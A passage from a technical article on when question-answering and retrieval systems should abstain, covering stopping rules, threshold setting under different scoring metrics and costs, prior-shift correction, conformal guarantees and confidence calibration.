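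The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because all 20 passages are paired with the same question. If the question asks for a year, the reader may give an unsupported answer from every passage that mentions one, while a question about an obscure name may produce no such errors. Suppose the error rate is 19% per passage for half of the questions and 1% for the rest. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one unsupported answer among 20 passages is 99% for the first half and 18% for the second, or 58% overall. If the reader always failed on either all 20 passages or none, the chance would stay at 10%.

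If an error on one passage made errors on the others less likely, the risk would be above 88%. That kind of dependence seems less plausible for passages that a retriever chose because they resemble the same question. The risk for a reader with a 10% error rate is probably between 10% and 88%. Developers need to measure it on whole sets of retrieved passages, because tests with one passage per question, such as SQuAD 2.0, can't measure it.

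### Using a low score to trigger another search

A low answerability score doesn't have to end in abstention. In IRRR, the system that Qi and colleagues built for questions needing several pages, it leads to another search. One of their examples asks how many copies were sold of the book whose character gave the toad *Ingerophrynus gollum* its name. IRRR handles it in a loop:

1. The retriever picks words from the question, here "Ingerophrynus gollum", and uses them as a search query.
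2. The reader combines the question with each retrieved paragraph in turn and computes an answerability score.
3. If any score passes the threshold, IRRR returns the answer with the highest score. Here none does.
4. A reranker chooses the most promising paragraph, which is about the toad, and adds it to the question.
5. The retriever picks new query words from the longer text, here "Lord of the Rings", and the reader tries again. This time it finds "150 million copies".

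The loop continues until an answer passes the threshold or the retrieved text reaches a maximum number of paragraphs. Wrongly abstaining does much less harm here than giving an unsupported answer. If the reader wrongly abstains, IRRR searches again and may still find the answer. If it gives an unsupported answer, the search ends before IRRR reads the paragraph it needed. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, IRRR reads at least 50 paragraphs per step. If errors are independent, keeping the chance of a false stop below 5% in a single step would therefore require an error rate of about 0.1% per paragraph.

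Qi and colleagues compared this stopping rule with versions of IRRR that always took a fixed number of steps. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Stopping rule | SQuAD Open | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability score | 60.9 | 78.4 |
| Always 1 step | 61.7 | 19.0 |
| Always 2 steps | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Always 3 steps | 41.7 | 78.2 |
| Always 4 steps | 38.3 | 76.7 |
| Always 5 steps | 25.9 | 72.8 |

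Most questions in SQuAD Open, the open-domain version of SQuAD, need only one paragraph. On these questions, using the answerability score to decide when to stop did slightly worse than always stopping after one step. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two paragraphs, it was only 0.2 points better than always taking three steps. The third step seems to help because IRRR sometimes picks an unhelpful paragraph and needs an extra search to recover.

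The score is more useful when a system doesn't know which kind of question it will get. With equal numbers of questions from the two datasets, the answerability rule would average 69.7 F1, while always taking two steps, the best single fixed number, would average 63.2. Choosing the best fixed number for each dataset would average 70.0, so the rule provides nearly all the benefit of knowing the question type in advance.

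Qi and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points on SQuAD Open from dynamic stopping, but the comparison is with a system that always takes three steps, and most of the questions need only one. Every question in both datasets had an answer, so the results show that IRRR can use the score to decide when to keep searching, but not whether it can use the score to decide when to give up.

More recent stopping rules have had similarly small advantages over a good fixed number of calls. In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that requires no training. It reached 55.0 F1 with an average of 2.98 calls, compared with 54.3 for a system that always made three.

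### One early mistake ends the search

Repeated searching creates a problem similar to that of comparing many passages, since a system that checks after every search has several chances to stop too soon. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, studied this with Search-R1, a language model trained through reinforcement learning to decide when to call a search engine. In a first test on 200 HotpotQA questions, 27% of its searches came after it already had enough text to answer correctly. A perfect stopping rule could have removed a quarter of the searches without changing the number of correct final answers.

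Luo then trained a small language model to judge, after each search, whether the evidence was sufficient. The system stopped searching the first time the judge's score passed a threshold. On 800 other questions, this reduced the number of searches by only 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.9% to 44.3%.

The judge often stopped searches too soon, although this reduced accuracy only slightly. It ended 69 searches early, and in 27 of those cases a separate reader could not yet produce the correct answer from the evidence. Only six questions went from right to wrong, largely because Search-R1 would have failed on many of the others anyway. Luo had chosen a threshold at which 91% of the judge's "stop" decisions were correct, but that figure was based on only 11 decisions, and it fell to 62% on the 800 test questions.

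In an earlier experiment in the same study, training a judge with plain "stop" and "continue" labels improved its ranking of the moments when stopping was safe, raising average precision from 0.73 to 0.83. But at its default threshold the judge stopped too readily, and correct answers fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. A judge that ranks most moments well can still end the search too soon if it scores one early moment too high.

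### Checking the evidence piece by piece

Several systems from 2026 look for the particular facts a question requires. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, to list what is missing for the next search query. On HotpotQA, the judge wrongly accepted incomplete evidence in 6.4% of cases and wrongly rejected complete evidence in 31.6%. If the search budget runs out first, the system answers anyway. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes a verifier that stops the search once the evidence covers every claim in an expected chain of reasoning. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) designed a system that can abstain after its last search, but they measured only the accuracy of its answers.

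Zhang and Sun (2026) tested abstention in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*. Their system, Certify, uses a language model to split a question into requirements before it searches. For "What is the population of Mark Twain's hometown?", it would first search for the hometown, then put "Hannibal" into the next requirement and search for that town's population. The model judges, one passage at a time, whether each passage states the required fact. Certify then accepts a passage only if the passage's title names the right subject or a second check confirms that the fact concerns exactly that subject.

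Certify makes the final decision by logic, without a threshold. It starts with the accepted facts and keeps adding conclusions whose requirements are all present until none remain. If the result includes an answer to the original question, the model answers from the smallest set of passages that supports it. Otherwise, Certify abstains and names the missing requirement.

To test this, Zhang and Sun paired each answerable question with a copy whose evidence they had deleted from the collection. They counted a decision as correct if the system gave the right answer when the evidence was present or abstained when it was missing, so always abstaining would score 50%. The table gives results for 2WikiMultiHopQA and then MuSiQue, two sets of questions that need several facts.

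| System | Right answers with evidence | Answers given without evidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 66.7% / 45.7% | 90.4% / 81.5% | 38.2% / 32.1% |
| S2G-RAG, with an untrained judge | 40.0% / 15.6% | 22.5% / 9.4% | 58.8% / 53.1% |
| HALT | 5.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 0.9% | 52.0% / 50.9% |
| Certify | 65.6% / 28.4% | 8.2% / 7.6% | 78.7% / 60.4% |

Nine of the eleven systems that Zhang and Sun compared with Certify scored below 50% on both datasets, worse than a system that never answers. Search-R1 was not designed to abstain, so its low score is unsurprising, but it gave far more right answers than Certify on MuSiQue. Zhang and Sun calculate that Certify makes more correct decisions than Search-R1 when at least 1% of questions lack evidence on 2WikiMultiHopQA, or at least 19% on MuSiQue.

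Certify's logic may not be essential to this result. Zhang and Sun also kept Search-R1's answers only when another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged the retrieved passages sufficient. With this check, 78.0% and 62.1% of decisions were correct, about as many as with Certify. For a system that only needs to decide whether to answer, adding a strong judge to an existing search model looks like the simpler choice. Certify needs 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with four for Search-R1 without the judge, but it can also show the user what is missing. Where Zhang and Sun could check, it identified the deleted requirement 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice.

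Searching more text made the decisions harder. On a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, Certify without its subject check scored between 46% and 50% on three datasets, no better than always abstaining. It often accepted a passage about something else with a similar name. Requiring the passage's title to name the right subject raised its scores to 63.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 58.6% on HotpotQA and 50.0% on MuSiQue. Some of the remaining errors came from the test, because Zhang and Sun could not find and delete every passage that stated a missing fact. Excluding the questions where they knew this had happened raised the MuSiQue score only to 52.2%.

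## Where should the threshold be set?

Certify decides by logic, but most readers produce a score, and developers must choose the value at which the reader starts to answer. They usually run the reader once on the development set, try many thresholds on its scores, and keep the one with the best F1. BERT's $\tau$ came from such a search. Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each of their readers on the SQuAD 2.0 development set and used it unchanged on the test set. This worked slightly better than letting each reader pick the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

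TensorFlow's *Evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* (2024), an adapted copy of a scoring program for the dataset, searches for the threshold that gives the highest total score. It starts with a system that abstains on every question and so scores one point for each unanswerable one. The system then answers one more question at a time, starting with the question where "no answer" is least probable. Answering an answerable question adds the span's F1 score, which is between 0 and 1, and answering an unanswerable question subtracts one point.

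Sun and colleagues adjusted the threshold of U-Net's verifier by hand. At 0.5, the system's F1 was about the same on answerable and unanswerable questions. Raising the threshold lowered the first score, raised the second and slightly improved the overall F1, so they submitted the system with a threshold of 0.7. (They describe the verifier's output as the probability that a question is unanswerable. But their loss trains it towards 1 on answerable questions, and a higher threshold makes U-Net abstain more, so it must be the probability that the question is answerable.)

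The official scoring script for Natural Questions chooses the threshold. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues, 2019) explains that a system submits a confidence score with every prediction, and the script calculates the best threshold from those scores. The script for TyDi QA does the same, according to PrimeQA's documentation. This inflates F1 a little, because the script picks the threshold using the correct answers to the questions being scored. The effect is probably small, since the script chooses only one number and there are thousands of questions. When a system is in use, the correct answers aren't available, so its developers have to set a threshold in advance.

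### What the two F1 scores reward

A threshold tuned for F1 is only as sensible as the metric. SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 F1 on the test set, even though it is useless.

The metric is also lenient towards some wrong answers. If the passage contains the answer, a completely wrong span scores 0, and so does abstaining, so the reader loses nothing by guessing. Leaving aside partial credit for overlapping words, the reader gets the best expected score by answering whenever

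$$P(\text{the span is right}) > P(\text{the passage has no answer}) .$$

Suppose the reader's chosen span has a 40% chance of being right, with a 35% chance that the passage contains no answer and a 25% chance that it contains one but the reader has picked the wrong words. Answering earns 0.40 points on average and abstaining earns 0.35, so the reader should answer even though its answer will probably be wrong.

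Natural Questions uses a different F1, which combines precision and recall over whole questions. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right. Recall is the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly, where a question counts as answerable if at least two of five annotators marked an answer. If the system gives $A$ answers, $R$ of them right, and $N$ questions are answerable, then

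$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2R}{A + N} .$$

Abstaining on an unanswerable question doesn't change these numbers, so it earns no credit, but it avoids the loss of precision that an unsupported answer would cause. A system that always abstains has a recall of zero and gets no credit.

This metric has its own implied threshold. One more answer, with probability $p$ of being right, changes the expected value of $R$ to $R + p$ and changes $A$ to $A + 1$. That raises F1 if

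$$\frac{R + p}{A + N + 1} > \frac{R}{A + N}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{A + N} = \frac{F_1}{2} .$$

A system should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is more than half its F1. The reader that Alberti and colleagues built scored 52.7 F1 on short answers in the development set, so its best threshold was about a 26% chance of being right. Its precision was 59.5%, meaning about two in five of the short answers it returned were wrong. F1 is a reasonable way to rank research systems, but few people would want a reference service that answers when it has a one-in-four chance of being right.

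The TyDi QA script also reports the highest recall a system can reach with a precision of at least 50%, 75% or 90%, which is more useful for choosing a threshold. A developer who can tolerate one wrong answer in ten can use the 90% figure to see what share of the answerable questions the system would still answer correctly.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Another approach is to decide how bad a wrong answer is and work out the threshold from that. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining is worth 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

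$$p - c(1 - p)$$

on average. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c} .$$

Suppose a right answer about the hospital bus saves a visitor 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 40. The loss is four times the gain, so $c = 4$ and the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a wrong answer wastes as much time as a right one saves, the threshold is 50%. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

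The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Chow's rule is often written in different units, with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and $d$ for declining. Answering then has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should answer when $p > 1 - d$. With $d = 0.2$, the threshold is again 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, since it should answer whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

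The table applies all three scoring methods to the opening example of the invented town website, where three of the ten questions were unanswerable. Each row gives the lowest confidence at which the system answers.

| Answers down to | Right | Wrong | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Natural Questions F1 | Points when $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
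| 0.77 | 4 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 70 | 71 | −3 |
| All questions answered | 5 | 5 | 50 | 59 | −15 |

Both F1 scores are highest when the system answers only if its confidence is at least 0.60. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, using that threshold is worse than switching the system off.

Applying the cost rule directly would not have found the best row either. The system gave its wrong answer about the hospital bus a confidence of 0.81, so with a threshold of 0.8 it would still have given that answer, for a total of −1. The rule requires the true chance of being right, and this system's confidence was too high. It is safer to search for a threshold on development data as usual, but to count points instead of F1. Here that gives 0.88, although a real search would need far more than ten questions.

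*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule loses its guarantee when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. That proposal supports setting different thresholds for spans and yes/no answers when there are enough examples of each.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, where the language model Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions without retrieved passages. They trained a second version of the model to judge the answers, and used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert its scores into probabilities. The system returned an answer only if this probability exceeded a threshold $\tau$ of 0.65 or 0.85. A right answer earned $1 - \tau$ and a wrong one lost $\tau$, which is the same penalty rule in other units. On new TriviaQA questions,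 the trained judge did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. With the same conversion, it also beat the filter on Natural Questions, but scored below a system that always abstains.

Under this scoring, the average score per question is

$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau) ,$$

so it is positive only if the share of right answers among those given exceeds the threshold. On the second dataset, that share must have been too low for at least one of the two thresholds. A developer can run the same check on any system with a cost-based threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and fewer than 80% of the answers are right, the system is doing more harm than good by its own developers' standard.

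Most tests of language models set the threshold at zero without mentioning it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test a guess can only help, and they note that this remains true when the model has searched for text and found nothing useful. They propose that each question should state a confidence level $t$, together with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This is the cost rule in reverse, since a penalty of $c$ gives a threshold of $c/(1+c)$. A level of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, and 90% with a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

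Unless a benchmark states the confidence level required for answering, no single system can be best for everyone. A system that abstains often and one that rarely does may be equally good readers that assume different penalties for wrong answers. SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, and its metric treats the two as equal when the question is answerable.

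### When the share of unanswerable questions changes

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another simply because a larger share of the second set is unanswerable. Unanswerable questions are more common in SQuAD 2.0's development and test sets than in its training set. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest this may be why tuning the threshold helped, and Sun and colleagues give it as their reason for moving U-Net's threshold away from 0.5.

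Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If $x$ is the question and its passage, and $\pi$ is the share of training examples with no answer, then

$$\frac{P(\text{no answer} \mid x)}{P(\text{answer} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{no answer})}{P(x \mid \text{answer})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} .$$

The first factor on the right measures how typical this text is of unanswerable examples rather than answerable ones. If only the share changes, from $\pi$ in training to $\pi'$ in use, that factor stays the same and the second becomes $\pi'/(1-\pi')$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of "no answer" should rise by

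$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi'}{1 - \pi'} - \log \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} .$$

In a BERT reader, adding $\Delta$ to the null span's score has the same effect as setting $\tau$ to $\Delta$.

In SQuAD 2.0, the share of unanswerable questions rises from one third (odds of 1 to 2) to one half (odds of 1 to 1), so the correction is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Adding this to the null span's score of 3.0 in the earlier example gives 3.69. The best real span scored 4.2, which is higher, so the reader still answers.

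By the same correction, U-Net's threshold should move from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the training odds of "answerable" are 2 to 1 for some question, doubling the odds of "no answer" makes them even, so an answerability probability of 2/3 in training corresponds to 1/2 on the test. Sun and colleagues' choice of 0.7 is close to this, although they found it by looking at F1 and the improvement was slight.

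The correction is much larger for Natural Questions. Alberti and colleagues balanced their training windows, although about 98% of all windows are empty. Raising the odds of an empty window from 1:1 back to 49:1 requires a correction of $\log 49$, or 3.9. They kept one empty window in 50, which divides the odds by 50 and gives almost the same correction, since $\log 50$ is also 3.9. With this correction, the null span in the example would score 6.9 and the reader would abstain.

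Alberti and colleagues didn't need this adjustment. Adding the same number to every null score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the official script finds an equivalent threshold with or without the correction. The formula is useful when a developer can estimate the share of unanswerable cases in the new setting but has too few labeled examples to retune the threshold.

The correction relies on some strong assumptions:

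- The reader's probabilities must be accurate for the mix of examples it was trained on. If it is already overconfident, the corrected probabilities will be wrong too.
- The developer must know the new share reasonably well. Near the extremes, small differences matter, and the correction from a balanced set is 3.5 for a share of 97% but 4.6 for 99%.
- The unanswerable examples in use must resemble those in training, and so must the answerable ones. Only their proportions may differ.

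Randomly discarding empty windows meets the last condition by design. A reader trained on crowdworkers' questions and then used on retrieved passages probably doesn't meet it, because the new negatives are different in kind and may be easier or harder to recognize. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct for that difference.

Pan and colleagues found that an early version of their Natural Questions reader was overconfident on questions with no answer anywhere on the page. They responded by sampling windows with no answer at different rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, which changes both the number and the kinds of negatives the reader is trained on.

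When a system reads many windows, the correction also applies only to each window separately. The system returns the best span out of about 30, so a threshold for whole questions still has to allow for the extra chances of error.

A reader becomes less trustworthy as unanswerable questions become more common, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 questions.

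| Unanswerable questions | Unsupported answers | Answers to answerable questions | Unsupported share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 84% |

On a test where half of the questions are unanswerable, as in SQuAD 2.0, one in ten of the reader's answers is unsupported. If the same reader is used on a small collection that lacks the answer to 80% of what people ask, almost one in three is unsupported. These are minimum error rates, because the reader will also choose some wrong spans in passages that contain the answer.

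If 800 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the reader answers 180 of the other 200, it can answer at most 20 of the unanswerable ones to keep unsupported answers at 10% of all its answers. It would have to abstain on 97.5% of unanswerable questions instead of 90%. A higher threshold can achieve that, but the reader will also abstain on more answerable questions. Before choosing a threshold, developers should label a sample of real questions, with the passages their own retriever returns, to find out how many have no answer.

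### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold tuned on development data worked well on past questions but has no guarantee on new ones. Conformal methods choose a threshold that provably limits the error rate under one assumption. They treat the reader as a black box, so its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

In a simple version, the developer collects 999 labeled questions that the reader has not trained on and decides that the chance of returning a wrong answer should be at most 5%. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many questions would receive a wrong answer, counting unsupported answers as wrong but not abstentions. The system then uses the lowest threshold that gives at most 49 wrong answers.

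The limit is 49 because the next question brings the total to 1,000, and 5% of 1,000 is 50. If the developer could choose the lowest threshold that gives at most 50 wrong answers on all 1,000 questions, and each question was equally likely to be the new one, the chance of answering the new question wrongly would be at most 5%. The developer can't check the new question, but it can add at most one wrong answer, so a threshold that allows at most 49 on the other 999 is at least as high. Raising a threshold never adds wrong answers, so the 5% limit still holds.

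The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that any of the questions could equally well have been the new one. This holds if the labeled questions are a random sample of those the system will receive, and it fails if users, documents or retrievers change. When half of all questions are unanswerable, the reader in the table above gives unsupported answers to 5% of all questions (50 per 1,000). If the share of unanswerable questions later rises to 80%, that figure becomes 8%, and the guarantee no longer applies.

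The 5% limit is also an average over both the random choice of labeled questions and the new question, so an unlucky sample of labeled questions can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. The limit doesn't apply to each type of question separately, so a system could make most of its errors on questions about dates and still meet it.

The guarantee's most important limitation is that it covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that always abstains therefore meets any limit. Users see only the answers, so if a system answers 20% of questions and gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions, a quarter of the answers they see are wrong.

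Terven and colleagues mention this difference when they describe conformal abstention, and their results illustrate it, although they didn't use a conformal method. On TriviaQA, the filter based on the model's own confidence answered 20.2% of questions and got 23.0% of those wrong, while the trained judge answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. The filter therefore gave wrong answers to 4.6% of all questions, and the judge to 4.5%. Both would meet a 5% limit on that rate, but the answers the filter gave were wrong much more often.

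The simple method can't be applied directly to the error rate among answers, because raising the threshold doesn't always lower that rate. On the town website, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 removes a right answer, the one about the war memorial, but keeps both wrong answers, so the error rate rises from 29% to 33%.

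## Does the score match the chance of being right?

A rule such as "answer only if the answer is at least 80% likely to be right" works only if the reader's confidence is accurate. The reader on the invented town website was overconfident, and the usual measure of such a mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

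$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's share of right answers and its average confidence. The table applies this to the best spans for all ten of the website's questions, including those on which the system abstained.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
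|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.5 | 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers gives 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.16. With ten narrower bins of equal width, the same answers give 0.26. The middle bin in the table looks nearly perfect only because two right answers with modest confidence offset a wrong one at 0.70, and such errors cancel less in narrower bins.

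A developer who wants to abstain on likely errors also needs the right answers to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve measures this. Suppose the website answers only its most confident question, then its two most confident, and so on:

| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 38% | 50% |

The area under this curve, here 0.24, is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower area is better. It can't reach zero, because half of the website's answers are wrong, but putting all five right answers first would lower it to 0.18. A random order would give 0.5 on average. Since the area averages over every possible threshold, researchers often also report the coverage at one level of accuracy. The website can answer 50% of the questions with 80% accuracy.

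### Ranking and calibration are different achievements

If the website gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.5, its calibration error would be zero, but the confidence would be useless for choosing which questions to answer. If it gave the five right answers 0.99 and the five wrong ones 0.98, the ranking would be perfect, but the calibration error would be 0.49.

Rescaling the confidence without changing the order of the answers can therefore correct calibration but not ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows mathematically that such rescaling doesn't close the gap to perfect selective prediction. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), rescaling cut the calibration error of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.181 to between 0.014 and 0.032. To improve the ranking, the study needed new information, such as whether the model changed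 its answer when the options were reordered. Combining three scores raised accuracy at 50% coverage from 62.3% to 67.4%.

Answerability scores have the same limit. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on blank passages in 2026 made worse predictions mostly because they separated answerable from unanswerable questions less well. Poorer calibration contributed very little.

Some researchers use "calibrated" both for scores that match the chance of being right and for scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) calls a language model's confidence well calibrated on a set of medical exam questions because its AUROC was 0.781. But AUROC measures only the ranking. On a harder medical dataset, retrieving text raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the AUROC was 0.506, about the same as guessing. The model's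 confidence therefore couldn't indicate which of those questions it was likely to get wrong without retrieval.

### When the questions are unfamiliar

Poor calibration harms the ranking when it differs between kinds of question. Kamath and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a BERT reader trained on the original SQuAD. They tested it on mixtures in which half of the questions came from SQuAD and half came from NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions. The reader got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 18% of the SearchQA questions, and between 40% and 48% on each of the other four datasets.

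As its confidence, the reader used the probability of its best span. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so the system answers too many of the unfamiliar questions and too few of the familiar ones. (Part of the low confidence on SQuAD came from the scoring. The test accepts several versions of an answer, while the training data gives only one.)

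Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the reader's answer was right. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the reader's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, but never the one used in the test. The table averages the results over all 20 pairings of training and test datasets, with the area multiplied by 100.

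| Source of the confidence | Area under the curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own probability | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible order | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap to the best possible coverage at 80% accuracy. Training it on SQuAD alone produced most of that gain, and including questions from another dataset added 2.4 points. Adding the same questions to the reader's own training data helped less, giving 51.8% coverage.

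Kamath and colleagues did slightly better without a calibrator by running the reader 30 times on each question, with random parts of the network switched off, and averaging the probabilities of its answer. This gave 57.5% coverage, and combining it with the calibrator gave 60.0%. The calibrator alone is more practical for a system that can't run the reader 30 times per question.

The calibrator may work partly by detecting which dataset a question came from. Its coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without passage length as an input, and passage length varies greatly between the datasets. Its advantage also nearly disappeared when all test questions came from SQuAD or all came from elsewhere. But rejecting questions just because they come from outside SQuAD would be too cautious, since the reader got many of them right. A detector trained to spot such questions reached only 37.9% coverage.

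Some apparent errors were also not real errors. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident TriviaQA answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62 were valid alternatives or slightly different spans. Among 100 right answers that the calibrator had rejected, 25 came from passages that didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. A system meant to answer only from its passages would be correct to reject those 25, although such rejections are scored as mistakes in this test.

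### What the question itself reveals

Kamath and colleagues' calibrator used very little information about the question. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave a similar calibrator the average of the reader's vectors for the words in the question and passage. Their reader was also trained on SQuAD, and they measured how often the calibrator correctly predicted whether an answer was right.

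On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, the reader's own confidence gave 58.2% accuracy and Kamath and colleagues' features gave 62.6%. Adding the vectors raised accuracy to 67.4%. Also giving the calibrator the vectors for a paraphrased passage, made by translating the text into another language and back, raised it to 69.2%. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose less, from 40.9% with Kamath and colleagues' features to 44.3%.

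A calibrator that received only a BERT summary of the question and passage, and was trained on examples marked as right or wrong, reached 63.5% accuracy. This was higher than with the reader's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the question and passage may be more informative than the reader's confidence.

A simpler explanation is that the calibrator learned to tell the datasets apart. Zhang and colleagues' plot shows that the vectors separate SQuAD from HotpotQA almost perfectly, but separate right answers from wrong ones much less well. If their reader was about as accurate as the one Kamath and colleagues used, which got 81% of SQuAD and 45% of HotpotQA questions right, a rule that predicted "right" for SQuAD and "wrong" for HotpotQA would be correct 68% of the time. Recognizing the dataset can't explain everything, because the full calibrator also raised coverage from 39.7%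 to 43.9% on four datasets absent from its training. But the calibrator's advantage would probably be smaller on similar questions from one source.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Karpukhin and colleagues' reader, which selects one of 100 retrieved passages and then a span. Multiplying its raw passage and span scores gave 10.4% coverage at 80% accuracy. Turning the scores into probabilities first raised coverage to 28.9%, because raw scores aren't comparable between questions. Adding the vectors raised it only to 30.5%.

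### Calibrating a retriever and reader together

The simplest way to rescale confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_i$ by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the passage about building the Forth Bridge, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "1882" from 0.94 to 0.74. The best span stays the same, so the reader's answers don't change. Developers choose $T$ using labeled questions that the reader has not trained on.

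In a retrieval system, the confidence should also depend on whether the retriever found a useful passage. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, treated the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible sets of retrieved documents $D$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_D P(D \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, D) ,$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. The first factor is the retriever's confidence and the second is the reader's. They worked with Karpukhin and colleagues' system on Natural Questions and gave each component its own temperature.

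Fitting the two temperatures jointly is difficult because the retriever either includes a document in its top ten or leaves it out, and this all-or-nothing choice provides no useful gradient for training. Dhuliawala and colleagues replaced the choice with a smooth approximation during fitting and chose the temperatures that made the correct final answers most probable.

| What they scaled | Calibration error |
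|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.1% |
| Reader only | 8.6% |
| Retriever and reader, fitted separately | 10.3% |
| Retriever and reader, fitted jointly | 2.9% |

Fitting the retriever and reader separately worked worse than leaving the retriever unadjusted. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the retriever's labels, which count any passage containing the answer's words as correct. If England won a tournament, for example, a passage saying only that England will host it would count as correct for the question of who won. Joint fitting avoids this problem because it judges the retriever by the final answer.

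The ranking improved much less. With temperature scaling, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 47.4 to 43.7, and the best possible area was 26.7. Scaling therefore removed 92% of the calibration error but only 18% of the excess area. (Dhuliawala and colleagues write that coverage rises with the threshold, but it falls.)

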